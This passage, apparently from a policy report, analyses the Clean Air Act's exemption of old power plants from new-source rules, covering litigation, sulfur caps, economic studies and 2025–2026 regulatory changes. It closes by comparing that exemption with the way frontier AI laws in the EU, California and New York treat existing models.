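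The boiler keeps its exemption if EPA measures emissions per hour, because the hourly rate has not changed. Measured per year, emissions have risen from 12,500 tons to 17,500, and that 5,000-ton increase is 125 times the amount that counts as significant. Running the boiler for just 16 more hours a year would be enough to reach that amount.

| Owner's choice | Hours a year | Sulfur dioxide (tons a year) |
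|---|---|---|
| Keep the worn tubes | 5,000 | 12,500 |
| Replace them under an hourly test | 7,000 | 17,500 |
| Replace them under a yearly test and add a scrubber | 7,000 | 2,100 |
| Replace them under a yearly test and agree to a cap on emissions | 5,000 | 12,500 |

The yearly test greatly reduces emissions only if the owner installs the scrubber, which would cost about $83 million at the $830 per kilowatt implied by Bumpers's figure. An owner who could not recover that cost would probably keep the worn tubes or accept the cap, and the boiler would continue emitting 12,500 tons a year.

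### Wisconsin Electric and the 1999 lawsuits

The first major case about a power plant began when Wisconsin Electric proposed to overhaul several old coal units. EPA decided in 1988 that the work was not routine and would extend the units' life. A federal appeals court agreed in 1990 but rejected EPA's calculation of the increase in emissions, which assumed that the renovated units would run at full capacity all year.

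EPA responded in 1992 with a rule that let utilities forecast their future emissions and leave out any increase caused by growing demand. According to *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, a 2006 draft by James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram, the rule also implied that a project needed no permit if emissions rose only because the plant had become more efficient.

EPA then became stricter. It began to reconsider its approach in 1996 and asked several utilities for records of past work in 1998. In November 1999, it had the Justice Department sue seven utility companies. It also took action against the Tennessee Valley Authority. The alleged violations went back 15 to 20 years. Many of the projects were much smaller than Wisconsin Electric's and involved parts such as steam tubes and turbine blades.

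The government asked for fines of up to $27,500 a day for each violation, and for the plants to install modern controls or close. The retrofit was a greater threat to most owners than the fines, since a fine at that level comes to about $10 million a year, while Bumpers put the cost of retrofitting a 600-megawatt plant at $500 million.

Utilities said that EPA had changed its interpretation of "routine" and was applying the new one to old projects. EPA denied this. Van Doren and Taylor side with the utilities, claiming that EPA had assured owners that the upgrades would not end their exemption. The complaint has some force because "routine" had no definition. But since 1990, utilities had known that replacing old parts with similar new ones could count as a modification if the work was extensive enough.

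The lawsuits led to new controls. By early 2006, Hsu reports, nine large power companies had agreed to install $3.9 billion worth of equipment. At Bumpers's price, that would equip about eight 600-megawatt plants. Such equipment also gives owners a reason to keep a plant open longer. Hsu doubts that this cancels the benefit for sulfur dioxide, and the arithmetic supports him, since a plant that removes 90% of its sulfur dioxide would have to run ten times as long to emit the same total.

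### The 2003 rule and its rejection

In August 2003, the Bush administration's EPA tried to end the argument over what was routine by issuing the Equipment Replacement Provision. Under this rule, replacing equipment would count as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the plant unit's value. The owner of a $600 million unit could spend up to $120 million on a project without risking the exemption.

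Van Doren and Taylor were sympathetic to the utilities but called this a dubious definition of routine maintenance, because an owner could rebuild almost an entire plant within five years. Hsu thought the definition would almost guarantee that no modification triggered New Source Review.

The rule never took effect. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, suspended it in December 2003 and struck it down in March 2006. The court reasoned that Congress had written "any physical change" into the law, and that replacing up to a fifth of a plant was plainly such a change. EPA could excuse trivial work, the court held, but only Congress could expand the exemption this much.

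In November 2003, EPA officials said that they would pursue only plants that violated the new rule, and Van Doren and Taylor expected the earlier lawsuits to end. But according to Hsu, the Justice Department was still pursuing its case against American Electric Power, perhaps the largest of those lawsuits, in 2006.

### Duke Energy's rebuilt boilers

Duke's boilers closely resembled the one in the example. The company's 30 coal-fired units in North and South Carolina had opened between 1940 and 1975. As part of rebuilding its unreliable boilers between 1988 and 2000, Duke replaced or redesigned 29 sets of tubes so that the units would last longer and could run for more hours each day. The units' hourly emissions did not increase. The government sued in 2000.

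Duke argued that a plant had not been modified unless its hourly emissions rate rose. The argument had a legal basis, because EPA's regulations for the 1970 performance standards measure an increase per hour, and Congress borrowed the definition of "modification" from those standards when it created New Source Review in 1977. A federal appeals court agreed with Duke in 2005 that the word had to mean the same thing in both programmes.

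The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* in 2007. It held that EPA could interpret "modification" differently for programmes with different purposes, and that the New Source Review regulations clearly referred to yearly emissions. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Duke's work was routine or whether EPA had changed its position unfairly.

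By the time Duke settled in 2015, 11 of the 13 units still in dispute had closed. Those units had therefore run for most or all of their remaining lives without the controls the government was demanding. An owner could gain a great deal from delay even if it eventually lost.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The yearly test is still in force, but EPA has made it easier for old plants to pass. In September 2025, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin revived a 2017 policy on how owners forecast emissions in his memo *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test* (2025). Under the policy, EPA will not "second-guess" the forecasts that owners or state officials make before a project, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *EPA Plans to Restore Policy Preventing ‘Second Guessing’ of Emissions Estimates* (2025). Zeldin's predecessor, Regan, had withdrawn the policy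 in his memo *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements* (2022).

In the example, an owner who forecast 5,010 hours after the repair would expect only 25 extra tons of sulfur dioxide and would not need a permit. If the boiler then ran 7,000 hours, EPA could still bring a case based on actual emissions, but by then the boiler would have been polluting at the higher level for at least a year.

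A second memo, Zeldin (2025), *New Source Review Program "Reactivation Policy"*, concerns idle plants. EPA used to presume that a plant out of service for two years or more had closed permanently, so restarting it required the same permit as building a new one. EPA now requires a permit only if the owner also makes a major modification. An exempt boiler can therefore sit idle for years and restart without new controls.

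In July 2026, the D.C. Circuit also rejected a general challenge to a 2020 rule that lets owners count a project's emission reductions at the first step of the test, according to National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026). If an owner rebuilds one boiler, adding 5,000 tons of emissions, and closes another in the same project, cutting 5,000 tons, the project passes at that step, and the owner doesn't have to count every other recent increase at the plant.

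According to E&E News' *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy*, environmental groups told the court that this was a loophole, while industry had long argued that the older rules discouraged upgrades. The court said individual projects could still be challenged if their emissions reductions and increases do not happen at about the same time. EPA had already dropped a 2024 proposal to revise the 2020 rule, according to Williams Mullen's *Everything Old is New Again* (2025).

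Large plants also need an operating permit, and opponents have used reviews of those permits to reopen New Source Review decisions, some of them decades old. EPA published a final rule limiting this practice on September 25, 2026. From October 26, opponents generally cannot reopen a decision if the public had a chance to comment on the original New Source Review permit and challenge it in court. Some review remains possible where the owner never obtained such a permit, as in the disputes over unpermitted upgrades.

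Other changes are still proposals. In May 2026, EPA proposed to let companies build the parts of a project that emit nothing, such as concrete pads and some buildings, before getting a permit. This would mostly help new plants, so it could slightly reduce the advantage of old ones. A House committee has approved a bill, H.R. 161, that would change what counts as a modification.

In 2026, a federal court in Michigan imposed a $100 million penalty for New Source Review violations at EES Coke Battery, which makes coke for the steel industry. According to National Law Review, the court also held several affiliated companies liable because of how much control they had over the plant.

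Existing coal units that undergo a large modification no longer risk having to meet a standard based on carbon capture, which EPA (2026) repealed in September 2026. EPA had set that standard under section 111, and it did not affect whether a project needed a New Source Review permit.

### Does the rule block useful upgrades?

Utilities argue that strict enforcement makes plants less efficient. In their best-known example, Detroit Edison proposed in 2000 to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would have saved fuel and made two units more reliable. An EPA official ruled that this would be a major modification. The company eventually agreed to keep the plant's output at its previous level, which reduced the benefit of the new blades. The National Coal Council, an industry group, called New Source Review "the greatest current barrier to increased efficiency at existing units".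 EPA itself concluded in 2002 that the programme discouraged some efficiency projects.

Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) tested this argument in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* and found that stricter enforcement reduced capital investment at vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on other inputs or emissions.

The 2006 draft sets out the method in detail. Bushnell and Wolfram compared coal plants without scrubbers with plants that already had them. An owner who had already bought a scrubber, by far the most expensive control, had much less to lose if the plant's exemption ended. The researchers treated 1998 to 2002 as the period of strict enforcement, since EPA requested the utilities' records in 1998 and the Bush administration had signaled a softer approach by the end of 2002. In simplified form, their equation is

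ln(input) = α·ln(output) + β·N·E + γ·N·P + plant effect + year effect + other controls + error

where N is 1 for a plant without a scrubber, E is 1 from 1998 to 2002, and P is 1 in 2003 and 2004. The input is capital, fuel, or operations and maintenance. Because the equation uses logarithms, β is roughly the percentage change at vulnerable plants relative to the others during strict enforcement, and γ shows whether they caught up later.

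Capital at the vulnerable plants was 6.1% lower during the strict period. Investment there picked up from 2001, and the gap had closed by 2004. Spending on operations and maintenance fell by a similar percentage, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Fuel efficiency hardly changed, and with data on nearly 900 units, Bushnell and Wolfram could rule out even a 1% worsening.

The 6.1% figure depends on which plants are included and how the analysis accounts for their output. The simplest comparison showed slightly more investment at vulnerable plants, but the difference was not statistically significant. Investment trends in the two groups had differed before 1998, partly because some owners were still installing scrubbers in the early 1990s. The trends matched only after the researchers excluded plants that had joined the national sulfur market in 1995. Even then, the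 effect was significant only when they used electricity sales in each state to predict plant output. They did this because a plant often shuts down during major work, which lowers its output just as spending rises.

The capital figures are also hard to interpret because they record the total cost of a plant's land, buildings and machinery, while the draft describes the result as a reduction in spending. Owners normally add only a small share of that total each year, so a 6.1% gap in the total would mean a much larger percentage cut in yearly investment.

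The fuel results are stronger evidence against the utilities' claim. If enforcement had blocked many valuable upgrades, plants without scrubbers should have fallen behind those that had them. But strict enforcement lasted only about five years and the data end in 2004, so the study would miss any effects of postponed work that took longer to appear. Upgrades at plants with scrubbers could also still face permit delays and requirements for other pollutants. And the study measures the effect of stricter enforcement, not how efficient the plants would have been without any modification rule.

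### Emissions under the threat of a lawsuit

Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2009) estimated how likely each plant was to face a lawsuit, based on its past emissions and investments. They found that shortly before the 1999 suits, emissions fell by about 10% at plants whose probability of being sued was one standard deviation higher.

This does not necessarily contradict Bushnell and Wolfram. Plants without scrubbers differed greatly in how likely they were to be sued, so an average across all of them could hide a reduction at the plants most likely to be sued. Owners may also have cut emissions only briefly, while the case against them was developing. Running a plant less or buying cleaner coal is much easier to reverse than installing a scrubber.

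The threat of a lawsuit changed gradually, which makes its effect hard to date. Utilities may have reacted to the information requests in 1998, or earlier, when EPA began reviewing its policy. Lange and Linn (2008) instead used the result of the 2000 presidential election, because the race was so close that utilities could not have predicted which administration would enforce the rule.

The deterrent effect on investment extended beyond power plants. List, Millimet and McHone (2004), whose work Bushnell and Wolfram summarize, studied plants in New York State between 1980 and 1990. They expected owners in nonattainment areas to be the most reluctant to modify a plant, because complying with New Source Review usually costs more there. They found that plants in those areas were less likely to be modified, but found little effect on closures. Areas with dirty air may also have had more declining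 industries, which would reduce investment even without the rule.

Bushnell and Wolfram's draft does find that, controlling for size and age, power plant units in counties that failed the ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire as those in cleaner areas. But the effect was weaker in states where many other counties also failed, and for coal units it disappeared in states where every county did. A utility in such a state could not easily build a replacement nearby under looser requirements. This may help explain why Clay and colleagues and Bialek and colleagues reached different conclusions about old plants in nonattainment areas.

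### Do upgrades increase pollution?

Critics argue that upgrades let dirty plants run more and stay open longer. An upgrade that improves efficiency reduces emissions per unit of electricity, but it also makes the plant cheaper to run, which gives the owner reason to generate more. This increase in generation, which economists call a rebound effect, can cancel some or all of the benefit.

If an upgrade cuts a plant's emissions per megawatt-hour by 4.5%, the plant's total emissions rise once its output grows by more than about 4.7%. The repaired boiler in the example increased its output by 40%. Upgrades that bring an unreliable plant back into regular use, as at Duke, are therefore much more likely to increase its emissions than upgrades that only save fuel.

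The effect on total pollution also depends on which other plants run less. Total emissions may hardly change if the upgraded plant replaces electricity from an equally dirty one, but they will probably rise if it replaces electricity from gas plants.

*The Affordable Clean Energy Rule and the Impact of Emissions Rebound* (Keyes, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) estimated the effect across the whole electricity system. In 2018, EPA proposed a rule that would require coal plants to burn fuel more efficiently and would exempt upgrades from New Source Review if they did not raise hourly emissions. The paper analyzed projections from EPA's model, which covers nearly 13,000 generating units and calculates the cheapest way to meet a fixed demand for electricity. The main scenario assumes that every coal plant becomes 4.5% more efficient at a cost of $50 per kilowatt.

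| Coal plants in 2030 | Compared with no carbon rule |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide per unit of electricity | −4.5% |
| Electricity generated | +4.0% |
| Total carbon dioxide | −0.6% |

Across all power plants, greater efficiency would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 47.4 million tons, but the shift toward coal would add back 32.4 million tons, about two-thirds of that cut. National emissions would fall by only 0.8%.

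The averages include increases in many places. The model combines similar plants into groups, and 93 of its 333 coal groups would emit more carbon dioxide than they would with no rule. Total emissions would rise in 18 states and the District of Columbia. The largest increase, 8.7%, would be in Maryland, where two coal groups that would otherwise have been idle or closed would keep operating. Sulfur dioxide would fall by 0.7% nationally but rise in 19 states.

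These results support the critics' description of how upgrades affect individual plants, but not the stronger claim that efficiency upgrades would substantially raise national emissions, at least by 2030. In the main scenario, carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 would be 0.6% higher than with no rule, partly because more coal plants would still be open, but a projection that far ahead is very uncertain.

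In these projections, national carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 would be 1,797 million tons with the proposed change to New Source Review and 1,798 million tons without it. EPA assumed that plants would become only 2% more efficient without the change. More than doubling that gain would make almost no difference to emissions because coal plants would also run more.

That comparison only partly tests the modification rule. EPA assumed how much efficiency owners would gain under each version instead of estimating it from their past behavior. It also assumed the same improvement at every coal plant and did not model repairs like Duke's, which mainly restored lost running time. Keyes and colleagues add that holding electricity demand constant probably makes the estimated rebound too small, since people could use more power if it were cheaper.

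## Sulfur caps and later rules that covered old plants

New Source Review applies to an old boiler only if its owner rebuilds it. The Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in Title IV of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, limited the total sulfur dioxide that power plants could emit, whatever their age. It made old and new plants pay the same price for each extra ton. The earlier rules remained in force and still required scrubbers on new coal plants but not on old ones.

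### The cap and the allowances

Congress wanted to cut annual sulfur dioxide emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level. According to EPA's *Acid Rain and Related Programs* (2015), 8.4 million tons of that reduction had to come from power plants. EPA issues a fixed number of allowances each year, each letting a generating unit emit one ton. The owner must hold an allowance for every ton the unit emits or pay a penalty. Owners can trade allowances and save unused ones for later years.

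Phase I began in 1995. According to EPA, it covered 263 units at 110 mostly coal-burning plants in 21 eastern and midwestern states, and another 182 joined later. Phase II began in 2000 and brought the total to more than 2,000 units, including smaller ones and some that burned oil or gas. Since 2010, the cap has been 8.95 million allowances a year, about half of what the industry emitted in 1980.

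Existing plants receive most of their allowances free. Biewald and colleagues explain that EPA set each unit's free allocation by multiplying its average annual fuel use from 1985 to 1987 by 2.5 lb of sulfur dioxide per million BTU in Phase I, and by 1.2 lb in Phase II. The Phase II rate equals the 1971 limit for new plants. Units that started operating after 1995 get no free allowances and have to buy allowances from other owners or at a yearly auction of those EPA holds back.

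For example, a boiler that burns 4 trillion BTU a year of the 3%-sulfur coal described earlier emits 10,000 tons of sulfur dioxide. It would have received 5,000 free allowances a year in Phase I and 2,400 in Phase II. Its owner could reduce emissions to those levels, buy allowances for the difference, or do some of each.

Congress permanently exempted most independent power producers that already had supply contracts in 1990 from Phase II of the programme. It also gave 50,000 extra allowances a year to units in ten midwestern and southern states.

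### Free allowances compared with exemptions

Biewald and colleagues call the free allowances a form of grandfathering because old plants receive them and new plants have to buy them. At an assumed price of $200 each, 8.95 million allowances are worth about $1.8 billion a year.

But free allowances do not give an owner the same reason to keep an old plant open as an exemption does, because an exemption is worth something only while the plant is running. The number of allowances depends on how much fuel the plant burned in 1985–87, so an owner who closes the plant later keeps the same allocation and can sell it.

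The table compares several arrangements for the boiler that emits 10,000 tons a year, again with allowances at $200. It leaves out all of the boiler's costs and income except payments for emissions.

| Arrangement | If the boiler runs | If the owner closes it | Yearly gain from closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt, with no charge for emissions | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| No free allowances | Pays $2 million | $0 | $2 million |
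| 2,400 free allowances, kept after closing | Pays $1.52 million | Receives $480,000 | $2 million |
| 10,000 free allowances, kept after closing | $0 | Receives $2 million | $2 million |
| 10,000 free allowances, lost on closing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the owner can keep the allowances after closing the boiler, closing it is worth $2 million a year no matter how many of them were free. A larger free allocation makes the owner richer whether or not the boiler closes. If closing the boiler means losing the allowances, they work much like an exemption. Biewald and colleagues themselves note that, in economic theory, tradable allowances are equally efficient however the government first distributes them.

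The owner would also save on allowances by replacing the boiler. A new one of the same size that met the 1979 standard would emit about 1,200 tons a year and need $240,000 worth of allowances, $1.76 million less than the old one. If the old boiler were exempt and only new ones needed allowances, replacing it would instead add $240,000 a year in allowance costs.

The programme charged old and new plants the same price for emissions but did not hold them to the same standard. An old 100-megawatt boiler running 4,000 hours a year emits 10,000 tons of sulfur dioxide. A scrubber that removed 90% of it would free 9,000 allowances a year, worth $1.8 million. Running the scrubber would use up much or all of that money, even before the roughly $83 million needed to install it. The owner would do better to buy cleaner coal or more allowances. The owner of a new coal boiler did not have that choice,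 so the programme reduced the old boiler's advantage without removing it.

The cap also changes how much an old boiler adds to national pollution. When allowances are scarce, each ton the boiler emits uses an allowance that another plant could have used that year or later, so keeping the boiler open mostly changes where and when pollution occurs. Estimates of the extra tons from exempt boilers, such as those by Bialek and colleagues, may therefore overstate the national increase for years when the cap was limiting emissions. Location still matters for health because some plants are upwind of many more people than others.

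### How far emissions fell

Emissions from plants in the programme fell by about 95% between 1980 and 2022. The totals below come from EPA's *Emission Reductions* (2016), *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023) and *2022 Progress Report At A Glance* (2024), and from earlier EPA figures.

| Year | Sulfur dioxide (million tons) |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 17.2 |
| 1990 | 15.7 |
| 2003 | 10.6 |
| 2008 | 7.6 |
| 2009 | 5.7 |
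| 2014 | 3.1 |
| 2021 | 0.94 |
| 2022 | 0.85 |

EPA's *What is the cause of the large decrease in electric utility emissions* attributes the drop that began in 1995 primarily to the Acid Rain Program. All 3,572 units subject to the sulfur rules in 2008 held enough allowances, according to EPOnline's *SO2 Emissions from Power Plants Continue to Decrease* (2009), and total emissions were already below the 2010 cap.

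The programme cannot explain most of the later decline. By 2014, emissions were about a third of the cap, so something else was keeping them down. The largest one-year fall since the programme began came between 2008 and 2009, during a recession. EPA's *Acid Rain Program Results* attributes the overall reduction to this programme, later regulations and "a rapidly changing energy sector".

### The expected cost of an equal standard

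Biewald and colleagues calculated that sulfur dioxide emissions would have fallen by 75% if the coal fleet as a whole had to average about 0.3 lb per million BTU, a much stricter limit than the Acid Rain Program's. They calculated that a similar rule for nitrogen oxides would also have cut those emissions by 75%.

They put the cost of both rules at up to $9.2 billion a year, or very roughly $900 per ton removed. That is more than four times the allowance price in the example, and high enough to make scrubbers worthwhile at many more boilers.

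| | 1996 conditions | With an equal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of coal power per megawatt-hour | $21.10 | $29.50 |
| Coal units more expensive than a new gas plant | 20 | 97 |

The cost of generating electricity from coal would have risen by 40%, but the average retail price of electricity would have risen by only 4%, because coal supplied about half of the country's power and customers also pay for the grid and other services. Ninety-seven units, most of them small, would no longer have been able to compete with new gas plants. They made up 6% of the coal capacity studied.

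Biewald and colleagues thought their cost estimate was high because they used current prices for control equipment and did not allow for innovation. They also did not count what owners of struggling plants might have saved by, for example, renegotiating coal contracts. For these reasons, even fewer plants might have closed.

But the result was sensitive to the price of gas power. When Biewald and colleagues added a tax of $10 a ton on carbon dioxide, about a third of coal generation became uneconomic. A coal plant emits roughly a ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a new gas plant about half as much, so the tax raised the cost of coal power relative to gas power by only about $5 per megawatt-hour. A similar fall in the cost of gas power would have had much the same effect. The 94% figure is therefore good evidence that most old plants could have afforded the controls in the late 1990s,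 but weak evidence of how they would fare once gas became cheaper.

### Later rules for existing plants

Pollution from old plants often crosses state lines, so EPA added regional limits. It capped nitrogen oxides in three stages between 2003 and 2015, and the last two stages added further caps on sulfur dioxide. Plants under the current limits, set by the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, emitted 592,000 tons of sulfur dioxide in 2021, 93% less than in 2005.

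The Good Neighbor Plan, a stricter plan for pollution that crosses state lines, is not in force. The Supreme Court blocked it in 2024, and EPA has begun repealing it, as Reilly reported in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (2026).

The Mercury and Air Toxics Standards of 2012 set limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from existing coal and oil plants. By 2021, mercury emissions from coal plants were 90% lower than before the standards, according to EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026).

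Carbon limits for old plants have had less success. Mondaq's *Power Plants See Fewer Emissions Regulations As EPA Repeals Greenhouse Gas Limits* traces them from the 2015 Clean Power Plan, which relied partly on shifting generation away from fossil fuels. In 2019, the Trump administration replaced the plan with the Affordable Clean Energy Rule, which required only modest efficiency improvements. The Supreme Court later ruled that EPA lacked the authority to set limits based on such a shift in generation.

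In 2024, the Biden administration issued much stricter standards. Coal plants that intended to keep running long term had to control 90% of their carbon dioxide, according to EPA's *Carbon Pollution Standards for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants Final Rule* (2024). According to a summary by the American Public Power Association (2026), which represents publicly owned utilities, the deadline for carbon capture was 2032, and some other plants could instead burn 40% natural gas by 2030. This time the standards covered old coal plants, but the standards for gas turbines still applied only to new ones.

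### What closed the coal plants

By 2015, about a third of US coal plants had closed or were preparing to close, although no one had imposed the equal standard that Biewald and colleagues studied. Supporters of the coal industry blamed the newer environmental rules, while others pointed to cheap natural gas and renewable energy.

To separate these causes, Linn and McCormack (2019) built a model of 3,500 generating units in the eastern United States. It represents how owners run their units each hour, install pollution controls, build new units and close old ones. They started with official-style projections made in 2005, then replaced them with what had actually happened by 2015.

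| In 2015 | Compared with the 2005 projection |
|---|---|
| Natural gas price | 30% lower |
| Electricity consumption | 20% lower |
| Wind generation | 10 times as high |

These three changes cut coal plants' profits by 89% and explain 80% of the coal plant closures between 2005 and 2015. Gas prices and electricity consumption account for nearly all of the effect. When Linn and McCormack added the nitrogen oxide caps and the mercury standard to their analysis, profits and closures changed little.

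The caps cost little partly because coal plants were already in decline. They would have cost the industry about $2.9 billion a year under the conditions projected in 2005, but they cost $0.4 billion under actual conditions because plants that ran less had less pollution to clean up. The finding that regulation hardly mattered therefore applies to a period of cheap gas and weak demand. The same rules could have closed more plants if gas had stayed expensive.

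Linn and McCormack did not model the sulfur dioxide caps, because allowances cost almost nothing by 2015. They counted only plants that had stopped running by that year, about 41 gigawatts of capacity. Owners had announced the retirement of roughly another 27 gigawatts, much of which closed later. The mercury standard took effect only near the end of the study period, so it may have influenced some of those later closures, although the model predicts that many of the units would have had low profits anyway.

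Linn and McCormack's results count against the claim that the exemption from new-plant standards alone kept old plants open, because exempt plants closed in large numbers once they earned less. Linn and McCormack did not test the effect of the exemption itself. The general replacement model predicts such closures when earnings fall. In the earlier worked example, a lasting 10.5% fall in revenue would cancel the 4.7 years that controls on new machines added to an old machine's life.

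The exemption could still have delayed closures, and Bialek and colleagues found a delay even after controlling for the relative price of gas. Gas prices and demand can determine how many plants close in a given decade, while the exemption affects which ones close and how soon.

### Coal's recovery in 2025

Sulfur dioxide emissions from coal plants rose by 18% in 2025, from about 597,000 tons to 705,000, according to Reilly. Coal generation rose by 13% as old plants ran more. Most of that increase came from seasonal factors such as a cold winter and higher gas prices, according to E&E News' *Coal is booming. Here's what it means for climate pollution*.

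The federal government has also used emergency orders to stop some owners from closing coal plants. The clean energy news site Canary Media describes a "flurry" of these orders. Unlike the exemption, they take the decision away from the owner. Future studies of plant lifetimes will have to separate plants kept open by these orders from those their owners chose to keep running.

In 2025, President Trump exempted 71 coal plants from stricter mercury and air toxics limits that the Biden administration had adopted the year before. EPA then repealed those limits for every plant in February 2026, leaving the 2012 standards in force. Among other changes, the repeal moved the limit on soot and similar particles from existing coal units back up from 0.010 to 0.030 lb per million BTU, according to Van Ness Feldman's *EPA Repeals the 2024 Updates to the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards*.

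The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group suing over the exemptions, argues that they encouraged owners to neglect pollution controls. FOX 35 Orlando's *Pollution from power plants spiked last year, report finds* reports that, by the group's count, sulfur dioxide emissions rose 24% at the 71 exempted plants and 12.6% at the others. NRDC's *Coal Pollution Spikes After Trump's Free Pass to Pollute* adds that emissions per megawatt-hour of coal power rose about 7%. An EPA spokesperson told Reilly that the standards had "little or nothing to do" with sulfur dioxide.

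The evidence for NRDC's explanation is weak. Owners had asked for the exemptions, so the 71 plants may have differed from the rest in other ways. EPA estimates savings from repealing the stricter limits only from 2028, which suggests that those limits were not yet costing owners much in 2025. By Reilly's figures, the increase per megawatt-hour was also smaller, between 4 and 5%. The Limestone plant in Texas reported an extra 12,500 tons, more than a tenth of the national increase, but its owner blames a broken monitor and says the true figure was lower.

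### The repeal of the carbon standards

EPA signed a partial repeal of the 2024 carbon standards on September 14, 2026, according to its *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*. The repeal removes the requirements for existing coal plants and the carbon capture standard for new gas plants that run most of the time, but keeps the efficiency standards for new and rebuilt gas turbines. EPA therefore once again regulates carbon dioxide from new plants but not from old ones.

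That may not last either, because on the same day EPA proposed to repeal its remaining greenhouse gas limits for power plants. The repeal would end the difference between old and new plants by leaving both without such limits. EPA expects to finish the rule in 2027, according to Boston 25 News' *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions*.

Environmental and health groups sued over the partial repeal in September, and 21 states followed on October 1. The states also told EPA that they intend to sue over its failure to regulate many gas plants. As of November 3, the court had not ruled on the merits, and the repeal was due to take effect on November 16 (Jones 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*).

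### Health benefits without a dollar value

EPA has also changed how it weighs the costs and benefits of air pollution rules. In a 2026 analysis of standards for new gas turbines, it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It said it would keep estimating changes in emissions but would not put a dollar value on their effects until it was confident enough in its models.

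EPA mainly argues that its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision". It also questions whether reducing pollution below the national air quality standards brings reliable benefits, and objects to counting reductions in fine particles as a benefit of rules aimed at other pollutants.

Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes each point. The institute notes that EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that scientific reviews have found no safe threshold for fine particles. Costs are uncertain too, but EPA still gives them a dollar value, and its turbine analysis discusses that uncertainty in only six lines.

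The dollar values come mainly from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to reduce their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. Researchers can reasonably disagree about the amount, but leaving it out of the total effectively sets it to zero.

The change matters a great deal for rules on old coal plants because much of the rules' benefit comes from reducing fine particles. When EPA reported the 2009 results, it cited an estimate that put the Acid Rain Program's health benefits at more than $120 billion for 2010 alone, about 40 times the cost. Under the new approach, an analysis of the same program would include the cost of about $3 billion and the tons of emissions reduced, but no dollar figure for the lives saved.

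## AI laws that apply only to new frontier models

Legislators writing rules for artificial intelligence must decide, as Congress did in 1970, whether to cover what already exists. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, three US states and the European Union now have statutes on the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text, produce computer code and do many other tasks. Keith (2026) reported in December, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

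A developer trains a model on a large body of data, adjusting billions of numbers called weights. It can then host the model, running it on its own computers and letting customers use it over the internet, or publish the weights so that anyone can download them and run a copy. The developer can change or withdraw a hosted model, but it has no control over downloaded copies.

No one appears to have published a comparison of AI laws with the Clean Air Act's exemption for old plants. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, draws lessons from the Industrial Revolution instead. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, uses "grandfathering" for an EU provision that gives older models a later deadline. The comparison with power plants is therefore an argument by analogy, and its predicted effects remain unmeasured.

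### Duties for new models and for all models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain the duties of a "provider", roughly the company that develops a model and offers it in the EU. Providers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models.

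If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale danger to public safety or society. Its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

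The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's duties on model providers will eventually cover both old and new models. Article 111 gives providers until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage,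 in a single incident.

The act's other main duties do not depend on a model's age. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk from its frontier models, follow it and review it every year. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using those models internally. A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who "has trained" or started to train a frontier model, so it includes a company whose only frontier models are old.

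The act ties only the transparency report to the deployment of a new model, so the framework duty is better read as covering older frontier models too. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, written by the law firm Fisher Phillips before the governor signed the bill, instead describes the framework as another document to publish when deploying a new model.

The act lists ten topics that a developer's framework must address but sets no required level of safety, so the developer will largely decide how much its framework does about older models. One topic is how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but for older models that decision was already made. A developer could probably comply while making few commitments about models already in service.

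New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March 2026 aligned it with California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* separates duties for new models from duties for all models, as California's law does. It shortens the normal deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

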